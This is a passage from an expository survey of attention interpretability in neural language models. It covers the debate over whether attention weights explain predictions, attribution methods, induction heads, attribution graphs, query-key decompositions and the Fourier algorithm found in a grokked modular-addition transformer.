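KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Such adversaries exist, though they are less extreme than the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time. How much they can change the attention without a large loss in performance depends on the task. On IMDb, an adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.906 when training did not reward changing the attention. For diabetes, the F1 score fell from 0.779 to 0.690 at a similar JSD (0.646).

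Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that the simple model performed poorly with the adversary's attention weights. On SST and IMDb it did worse than with equal attention to every word. Anaemia was an exception, possibly because the adversary differed less from the ordinary model there. They take the poor scores as evidence that ordinary training makes attention weights meaningful. That seems right, but the scores also show that an accurate classifier can have a heat map that highlights the wrong words, so the architecture does not guarantee an informative heat map, even if ordinary training tends to produce one. The third test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, but a model may not have relied on them in a particular case.

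### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The two sides also disagreed about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace assumed that if two very different heat maps go with the same prediction, neither can show what was responsible for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that finding a second one doesn't make the first false. They considered uniqueness irrelevant when an explanation only needs to be plausible, but reasonable to require of a faithful account of how predictions depend on inputs. That is why they looked for adversaries themselves.

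Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this criticism. They conceded that the model might be unlikely to produce their alternative attention weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They thought a model should highlight all of these explanations, but allowed that others might be satisfied with one sufficient set of words. Jain later published a reply to the criticism, which he and Wiegreffe summarise in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). He agreed that researchers should study the trained attention mechanism rather than a single heat map, but asked why they then print heat maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that several valid causes can exist, and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

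An attention heat map might support the claim that a model drew mostly on a particular word, or the claim that it would have decided differently without that word. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word alone would make a model call it negative. If the model gives "terrible" an attention weight of 0.9, the first claim is true, whatever alternative weights exist. But this doesn't mean the model would have decided differently without "terrible", since "awful" would have been enough. Alternative attention weights are evidence only against the second claim, which is the one most readers of a heat map have in mind.

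Another possibility in recurrent models is that the vectors for "waste" and "was" contain much the same information, because the network has spread it across the text. The two heat maps would then show two places to collect the same evidence, so it would be a mistake to call them rival explanations. The search for alternatives can't distinguish this case from one where the text contains two separate pieces of evidence.

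Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten make a more sweeping objection, which *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes in its survey of the debate. They argue that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the network. This goes too far for the models of 2019, since researchers did change their attention weights while holding everything before them fixed. The objection is more serious for networks with many layers, where changing one layer's attention also changes the input to every later layer.

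By 2023, little of the original disagreement between Jain and Wiegreffe remained. They agree that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under some conditions, and that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model. They also agree that researchers have to justify the criteria they choose, because nobody knows the true explanation in advance.

### Input attribution as an alternative

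In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why researchers were using attention to explain predictions. Most of the studies they reviewed aimed to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the likely user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods, also called saliency methods, are designed for this task. They typically account for the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights reflect only one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since researchers could use the gradients themselves.

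The simplest of these methods uses the gradient of the output score with respect to a word's embedding. Bastings and Filippova point out that this measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the input did, and not how much the actual input contributed. In the function $f=3u+v$, the output is very sensitive to *u*, but if *u* is 0 then it has contributed nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects for this. A further problem is that the gradient can shrink to almost nothing once a model is confident, even for a word that made it confident. Integrated gradients therefore averages over *m* steps between a neutral baseline *b*, such as a row of zero vectors, and the real embeddings *e*:

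$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_i}f\Big(b+\frac km(e-b)\Big)\cdot(e_i-b_i).$$

Other methods pass a relevance score backwards through the layers, or blank out one word at a time and rerun the model. Most of them take little more work than reading off the attention weights. Computing a gradient takes one extra backward pass and at most a few lines of code.

The argument is persuasive for the goal that Bastings and Filippova describe, but it doesn't make attribution scores correct. Blanking out a word creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. One score per word also can't show how words work together. The methods may also disagree with one another. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues compared attention with five attribution methods, including integrated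 gradients, and found only slight agreement among them all. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test, which weakens the correlation experiment that both sides had accepted in 2019. A low correlation between attention and gradients shows that at least one of the two rankings is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

### From recurrent classifiers to language models

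The 2019 tests apply only partly to today's language models. In a recurrent classifier, the network has already moved information between words before attention adds up the results, which is why equal attention weights often do so little harm. In a GPT-style model, only the attention heads move information between positions, since the MLPs process each position separately. Even in older models, the importance of attention varied with the task. Bastings and Filippova cite experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal attention weights made translation much worse, while random ones barely affected text classification. A language model presumably couldn't work at all if every head attended equally to everything, but this doesn't mean that each head is important. Kadem and Zheng cite studies in which researchers removed most of a transformer's heads without a catastrophic loss of performance.

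Linking a vector to its own word is also difficult in BERT, and work on tracing attention through its layers shows that the difficulty grows with depth. Attention can be misleading in BERT too. According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models, including BERT, to keep attention away from words that they still relied on. Serrano and Smith's test is harder to adapt to models that choose among a whole vocabulary. They noted that a change of decision means little in such models, because almost any change might switch the choice between two similar words.

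There are also far more attention weights to examine. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, with 40 layers of 40 heads, produces about 160,000 rows of them for a 100-token input. They conclude that attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, though it remains important for understanding how transformers work in general.

Recent observations of language models fit this view. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. In the condition where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it did not. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention in 36 matched cases,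 and the one that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. However, both studies averaged over heads, so they could easily have missed one or two heads that did affect behaviour.

### Redistributing attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) act as relays that carry context forward through a text in language models. If they do this through the attention they receive, giving them more should help the model use distant context. Dangal and Shakya added a constant bias δ to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax.

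Before looking at behaviour, they checked that the attention had moved. With a bias of δ = 2, the average attention weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%. Larger increases might be expected, because a bias of 2 multiplies a function token's attention weight by about 7.4 relative to that of any other token. The increases may be small partly because some heads already gave these tokens most of their attention, which left little room for more.

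The predicted improvement mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant benefit at any distance. In OPT-1.3B, the bias reduced the degradation with distance by up to 2.8 percentage points at short range and increased it by up to 1.5 points at longer range, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by 5 points in one condition, but that result comes from only two runs and a bias of 0.1, which should barely affect attention, so it may well be noise.

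In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya found that inserting a comma at a clause boundary harmed predictions less than inserting a random content word. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the comma did about a quarter as much damage. They argue that a new comma gives the network an extra position at which to compute something, while the bias only directs more attention to existing positions. On this view, function tokens help through the contents of their vectors, not the amount of attention they get. However, the random words were also inserted at random places, which may explain some of the difference.

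Dangal and Shakya's last experiment supports their view less than they believe. They gave models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the right name outranked the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. They say this contradicts what one would expect from attention. But by their own measurements, attention falls off faster with distance in the Llama model (by 90% at 80 tokens, compared with 82% in OPT-1.3B), so the model that lost more attention also did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention is lower, and this does count against a simple link between attention and performance. However, this evidence is uncertain because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

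The null result of the biasing experiment is more informative, but it has limits. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the most important results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also treated all heads alike. Their experiment is good evidence that average attention to a class of tokens is a poor guide to how much those tokens matter, but a particular head's attention to a particular token may still be essential to a prediction.

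Researchers who use attention patterns today often combine them with interventions on individual heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to tell correct from incorrect outputs by the attention patterns alone. Since this shows only an association, the study then set the outputs of the most informative heads to zero to see whether the predicted token changed, with randomly chosen heads as a comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) builds the intervention into the score itself. For one head, the importance of token *t* is the average over *N* examples of

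$$\lambda_n\cdot a_{n,t}\cdot\lVert v_{n,t}\rVert,$$

where $a_{n,t}$ is the attention weight on the token, $v_{n,t}$ is its value vector, and $\lambda_n$ is the change in the probability of an answer when the researchers copy the head's output from a clean run into a corrupted one. A bright spot on the heat map therefore counts for nothing if the head has no effect on the answer. Like the norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues, however, the score ignores the direction of each token's vector.

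## Explaining why a head attends and what it moves

An attention pattern shows where a head attended, but not why it attended there or what it moved. Both depend on the head's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues showed how to study the two questions separately.

### Two matrices for each head

Let *X* be the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors at all the positions. The head's queries are the rows of $XW_Q$ and its keys are the rows of $XW_K$, so the full table of scores is

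$$S=\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}.$$

Applying the softmax to each row, with later positions left out, gives the attention pattern *A*, and the head's outputs are the rows of

$$H=A\,(XW_V)\,W_O=A\,X\,W_{OV},\qquad W_{OV}=W_VW_O.$$

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results in this calculation, and they are partly arbitrary. If we multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix *M*, and $W_K$ by the transpose of *M*'s inverse, every query and key changes but $W_{QK}$ stays the same. So the individual entries of a query need not mean anything, even though the query-key matrix as a whole has a definite effect.

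In the formula for *H*, the pattern *A* is on the left of *X* and the output-value matrix, $W_{OV}$, is on the right. *A* mixes the rows of *X*, which belong to different positions. $W_{OV}$ transforms every row in the same way, wherever the head sends it. The query-key matrix affects the output only through *A*.

If we run the network once, record *A*, and run it again with *A* fixed at the recorded values, *H* is a linear function of *X*. We can then divide the output exactly among the input vectors. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, even the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues find this very useful, but it explains only what the heads moved. If a head's attention weight on "Sally" was 0.9, we can calculate how much this raised each logit, but not why the weight was 0.9 rather than 0.1.

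### Skip-trigrams in one-layer models

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the parameters alone answer both questions. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position *i*, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix. If we ignore normalisation and the encoding of position, the logits at position *i* are

$$\ell_i=e_iW_U+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a^{h}_{ij}\;e_jW^{h}_{OV}W_U,$$

where *h* runs over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the second term, $e_jW^h_{OV}W_U$ is the effect on all the logits of attending fully to token *j*. The score behind $a^h_{ij}$ is proportional to $e_iW^h_{QK}e_j^{\top}$, which also depends on just two tokens. This is where the two huge vocabulary tables for each head come from.

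Combining one entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern made of an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Any number of other tokens can come between the first two. Many of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found copy a token. Some of these handle words that the tokenizer splits differently depending on whether a space precedes them. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but is otherwise split into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", the head attends to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

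Some skip-trigrams are mistakes. To complete "keep … in mind", a head has to attend from "in" to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". To complete "keep … at bay", it has to attend from "at" to "keep" and raise the logit of "bay". But the head takes the same vector from "keep" in both cases, so it also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The term for the current token could counteract this by lowering "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors, which would be hard to understand from the model's outputs alone.

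To summarize a whole head, they looked at the eigenvalues of its output table, $W_EW_{OV}W_U$, where $W_E$ holds the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits, as copying requires. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. The measure is imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

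Reading the tables one entry at a time can also mislead, because attention weights must add up to 1, so a high score for one token lowers the weight on the others. Suppose the right token after "A C Q" or "B D Q" is "T", and after "A D Q" or "B C Q" it is "F". No sum of skip-trigrams can solve this, because the answer depends on the combination of the first two letters, but two heads can. The first head attends to "B" if it is present and moves nothing from it. Otherwise it attends to "C", which raises "T", or to "D", which raises "F". The second head attends to "A" if it is present and moves nothing from it. Otherwise it attends to "C", which raises "F", or to "D", which raises "T". In the first head's tables, "B" looks irrelevant because it affects no logit, but its high score keeps the head from attending to "C" or "D".

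### Composition and the induction head

In a two-layer model, the heads of the second layer read vectors that the first layer has already changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can affect the second head's queries, keys or values. If it affects the values, the two heads together act like one more head:

$$A_2\,(A_1XW_{OV,1})\,W_{OV,2}=(A_2A_1)\,X\,(W_{OV,1}W_{OV,2}).$$

Composition through queries or keys is different because it changes where the second head attends. In small two-layer models, its main use seems to be to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Take a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again:

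1. At the position of "Sally", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a transformed copy of "Aunt" to the residual stream.
2. In the second layer, the key at "Sally" therefore contains the information that "Aunt" came just before.
3. The query at the second "Aunt" matches this key, so the induction head attends to "Sally".
4. The head's output-value matrix copies "Sally", which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token.

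The second step shows up in the formula for the score. If the first-layer head always attends to the previous token, the vector at position *j* is roughly $e_j+e_{j-1}W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}$, and the induction head's score becomes

$$s_{ij}\propto e_iW_{QK}e_j^{\top}+e_iW_{QK}\big(W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\big)^{\top}e_{j-1}^{\top}.$$

The second term compares the current token with the one before position *j*. If the matrix in the middle matches each token with itself, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If there is none, the head attends to the first token and does nothing, like the attention sinks in larger models.

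Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. They gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together was no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also calculated the eigenvalues of the matching matrix and the output table, which were strongly positive for all the induction heads, as they should be if the account is right. Their first description was a little too simple because a bug in their software had hidden some of the composition. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

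The same connection exists in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) separately trace a head's queries, keys and values back to earlier components. Over 100 prompts, they looked for the previous-token heads that earlier patching experiments had linked to the keys of induction heads. These heads appeared in 98% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 among the earlier heads. But a large contribution does not always mean a causal effect. Components in the first layer received high scores whether or not the prompt contained the task, so they seem to act as a constant background.

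An induction head's heat map therefore correctly shows that the head took information from "Sally", but not that it attended there because of the first "Aunt". Gradients may not show this either because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, small changes to the key barely affect a head's attention weight when the head is already attending almost entirely to one position.

### What MLP layers add

Multiplying out the matrices works because, once the attention patterns are fixed, every remaining step in these models is linear. An MLP has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so we can't combine them in the same way. In the 512-dimensional model described earlier, an attention layer has about 1.05 million parameters and an MLP has about 2.1 million, so two thirds of the parameters are in the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues think attention-only analysis covers even less than the remaining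 third, because many heads interact with MLPs.

MLPs change the vectors from which a head computes its queries and keys, and they also process what the head moves. In a one-layer model, we can still write each neuron's input as a sum of contributions from tokens, and the neuron's output affects the logits linearly. But this is useful only if the neuron has a recognisable meaning, and Elhage and colleagues found most neurons much harder to interpret than heads.

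### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using millions of features. Training keeps only about a hundred features active at each position, and many respond to a recognisable concept. For a particular prompt, they add error terms to correct for differences between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

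Features then influence one another linearly. If feature *s* has activation $z_s$, its direct effect on a later feature *t* is

$$E_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from *s* to *t*, including those through attention heads. The total input to *t* is the sum of these effects. Drawing features, input tokens, error terms and output logits as points, and the effects as arrows, gives an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the part that most affects the output.

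Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their graph had three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affected where the heads attended, which the graph leaves out.

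This omission is more serious on other prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and arrows in the graph run directly from features for the first "Sally" to the answer. In effect, the graph explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. The induction step is missing, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a kind of regression from the earlier work on two-layer models. They had the same problem when the model had to choose among 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the label "B" in the question, but not to anything that made 1945 the right choice.

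Fixing the attention patterns directly causes these gaps, however many of the other steps the graphs cover. Ameisen and colleagues fixed the patterns to keep the effects between features linear, which makes each effect well defined. Explaining the patterns as well is harder because an attention score depends on two positions at once. An explanation must therefore account for pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows quickly.

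### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, calculated these pairs. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features plus an error. Let the vector at the query position be $x_i=\sum_p f_p+r_i$ and the vector at the key position be $x_j=\sum_q g_q+r_j$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the errors. Multiplying out the score gives

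$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_p\sum_q f_p\,W_{QK}\,g_q^{\top}+\text{terms with }r_i\text{ or }r_j\Big).$$

Each term in the double sum shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and inspect the largest.

They also needed to know which heads were responsible for each arrow in the graph, but an arrow between distant layers can pass through very many combinations of heads. They therefore put features at every layer. Each arrow then crosses only one attention layer and splits into one share per head. However, the effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

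For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the text attended to it because it was a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. The earlier step also differed somewhat from the two-layer account. The heads that moved "Aunt" to "Sally" did so largely because features for a first name matched features for a title, not simply because "Aunt" was the previous token. Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the effect of position, which presumably also matters.

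Another case from Kamath and colleagues shows how much can depend on which heads attend. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the right colour and compares it with the colour in the question. In both cases the model's judgement drew on features at "banana", but the differences between these features did not explain the different answers.

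Two groups of heads attend from the colour word to "banana". The first does so if the colour fits, and its output-value matrices turn the information from "banana" into a feature for plausible properties. The second does so if the colour doesn't fit, and produces a feature for discordant statements. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the first group's attention scores and lowered the second's, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

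This is strong evidence for the mechanism on these prompts, because the experiment changed the reason for attending and got the predicted answer. But Kamath and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method explains scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. They can calculate those too, but have to search by hand for the ones that reduced attention. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so features alone don't determine the score. The error terms can also hide important steps. In the question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to "correct answer" features, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computed those features.

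### Finding the directions that a head compares

Methods from 2026 look for the reasons behind a score without training an autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that a head might compare, such as the category of an item in a list. They collect pairs of a query *q* and a key *k* that match in this property and pairs that don't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then calculate

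$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\big[q^{\top}k\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb E\big[q^{\top}k\mid\text{no match}\big].$$

With *q* and *k* written as rows, $q^{\top}k$ is a table of the products of each entry of *q* with each entry of *k*. Effects unrelated to the property should cancel in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta C$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

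Lee and colleagues first tried this method on small attention heads trained on data with two known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough for both properties. Swapping two keys' components along the recovered directions moved all the attention from one position to the other, while swaps along random directions had much less effect. When the head had too few dimensions for both properties, it stored them in superposition and the method no longer separated them.

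They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B. Some heads in these models attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruits. For each of the five categories tested in Llama, one pair of directions was enough. Swapping these components between items moved much, but not all, of the attention to the wrong category, so the heads must also use other information.

A second test used prompts such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about where the jam is. Some heads found the right box partly by its place in the order, which took two or three dimensions, and partly by the identity of the object, which took nine or ten. Swapping both kinds of information shifted most of the attention. Since an attention score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also divide it into parts due to order, identity and an unexplained remainder. Reporting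 the remainder helps readers avoid treating the two properties as the whole reason. The main drawback is that researchers have to think of a property before they can test it, and the model may not divide its information in the same way.

An alternative is to take the directions from the query-key matrix itself. Its singular value decomposition is

$$W_{QK}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k^{\top}v_k,$$

where each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is its partner on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. There is no obvious reason why these mathematically convenient directions should correspond to features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove that they do in a simple case. If training rewards a head for attending whenever one feature is present in the query and another in the key, and the features are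 spread evenly in all directions, then the trained matrix has a single pair of directions, which matches the two features exactly. In a small trained model with 100 features, 20 such pairs lined up with the singular directions. In real models, the true features are unknown, so the evidence is indirect. A few directions should account for most of a score if the theory is right, and this was the case in GPT-2 and Pythia.

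*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that uses these directions to trace why a head attended to a particular token. ACC++ splits the residual-stream vector into the outputs of all earlier components, then splits each output along the singular directions. Each resulting piece is a candidate signal. The method uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that produced the removed signals.

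The original version, ACC, which Franco and Crovella present in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the score for a token minus the average score for the others. ACC++ uses the real attention weight, so it takes account of the competition between tokens. It also needs far fewer connections. These are the results for prompts that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. If Mary and John go to a shop and "John gave the bottle to" comes next, for example, the model should continue with "Mary":

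| Model | Connections per prompt, ACC | Connections per prompt, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The test in the last column is fairly lenient. One language model wrote a short description of each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if a judge model accepted the description significantly more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in the largest model failed it.

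Earlier research had labelled one head in GPT-2 small a "name mover" because it copies the right name to the end of the sentence. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", this head attends to "Kelly" largely because earlier heads have marked that name as the second item in a pair. That can't work when the right name comes first, so the head then relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The label "name mover" correctly describes what the head moves in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to the name, and the reason differs between the two.

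Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold comes from a rule of thumb. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce an important signal. It therefore explains why a head attended in terms of earlier components, some of which may be as hard to explain as the head.

### Computations spread over several heads

A single head may not be a sensible unit to explain, though most researchers assume it is. Heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a group can do something that none of its members does alone. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between a name and a date. A second head does the same with the date and the opening marker, moves almost nothing from the marker, and has an output-value matrix that is the negative of the first head's. The date's contributions cancel, so the two heads together move only the name. Someone who studied them one at a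 time would correctly conclude that the first moves names and dates and the second removes dates, but would miss their combined effect.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for this kind of sharing in an 18-layer model. They trained networks to imitate an attention layer using features. Each feature had its own attention pattern, made by adding and subtracting the patterns of the layer's heads. They then trained a version that limited each feature to one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. The restriction was bound to cause some loss, but the size of the difference suggests that many natural units of attention involve several heads.

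They may also involve several layers. Jermyn and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that one autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same total error.

If this is right, even a perfect account of one head's query-key matrix may explain only a small part of why the model moves a piece of information. Experiments on single heads also become harder to interpret. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Ablating one head could therefore have little effect even if that head contributed heavily to the behaviour.

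Some researchers split the attention parameters into simpler components instead of treating the head as the basic unit. In one example from *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a head attends from a repeated "John" to the first one, and ablating the components that respond mainly to "John" greatly weakens this attention.

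## Reading an algorithm directly from the weights

Multiplying out the matrices of a one-layer, attention-only model gives complete tables of skip-trigrams, but the method fails once the model has MLPs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) got further by choosing an easier task. They trained one-layer transformers with MLPs on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and then worked out the algorithm in the trained parameters.

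### Modular addition with waves

The input to the main network is "*a b* =", where *a* and *b* are numbers from 0 to 112. The correct output *c* is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It first memorised these and did badly on the rest for about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

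The trained network treats each number as an angle. Let $w_k=2\pi k/113$, where the whole number *k* sets the frequency of a wave. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* into $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identities $\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$.
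3. The last matrices compare the sum with every possible answer *c*. They multiply the cosine from step 2 by $\cos(w_kc)$ and the sine by $\sin(w_kc)$, and add the two products. The total equals $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest, at 1, when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for several values of *k* to get the logit of each *c*.

For example, adding 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1 starts with angles of 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.866 and 1. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which correspond to 30°, or one o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, the answer 2 scores 0.866 and the answer 7 scores −1.

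A single wave barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. In the real network, the wave with *k* = 14 gives 1 to the correct answer and 0.998 to an answer that is too high by 8. But the wave with *k* = 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990. The network uses five frequencies, and if they all counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

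Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Each dimension of the embedding is a list of 113 numbers, one per token. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in these lists, and the later parts of the network used five of them (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Nanda and colleagues also multiplied the MLP's second matrix by the unembedding matrix to get a table of each neuron's effect on each logit. A cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies reproduced this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

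The heads could also be read from the parameters. At the "=" position, a head divides almost all its attention between *a* and *b*. If it gives *a* an attention weight of *A*, its output is approximately

$$A\,f(a)+(1-A)\,f(b),\qquad A\approx\tfrac12+\alpha\,(\cos w_ka-\cos w_kb)+\beta\,(\sin w_ka-\sin w_kb),$$

where *f* is what the head moves, and α and β are constants. Since *f* also consists of sines and cosines, multiplying this out produces terms such as $\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)$, which step 2 needs. Attention therefore does part of the arithmetic in two of the four heads. The other two heads have attention patterns that are just as regular, but their attention weights on *a* add up to 1 and they move almost the same thing. Their combined output is therefore always about $f(a)+f(b)$, however the two patterns vary. Someone looking at the heat map of either head alone would probably think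 that the variation mattered.

The MLP was the one step that Nanda and colleagues could not derive from the parameters. They instead ran the network on every pair and compared the neurons' activations with the waves that step 2 predicts. Along each of the ten directions that the last matrices read, the predicted wave explained 93–98% of the variance, so this part of the account describes the MLP's output very well.

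They then tested the account by replacing parts of the network with the corresponding steps of the algorithm. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions of the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
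| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

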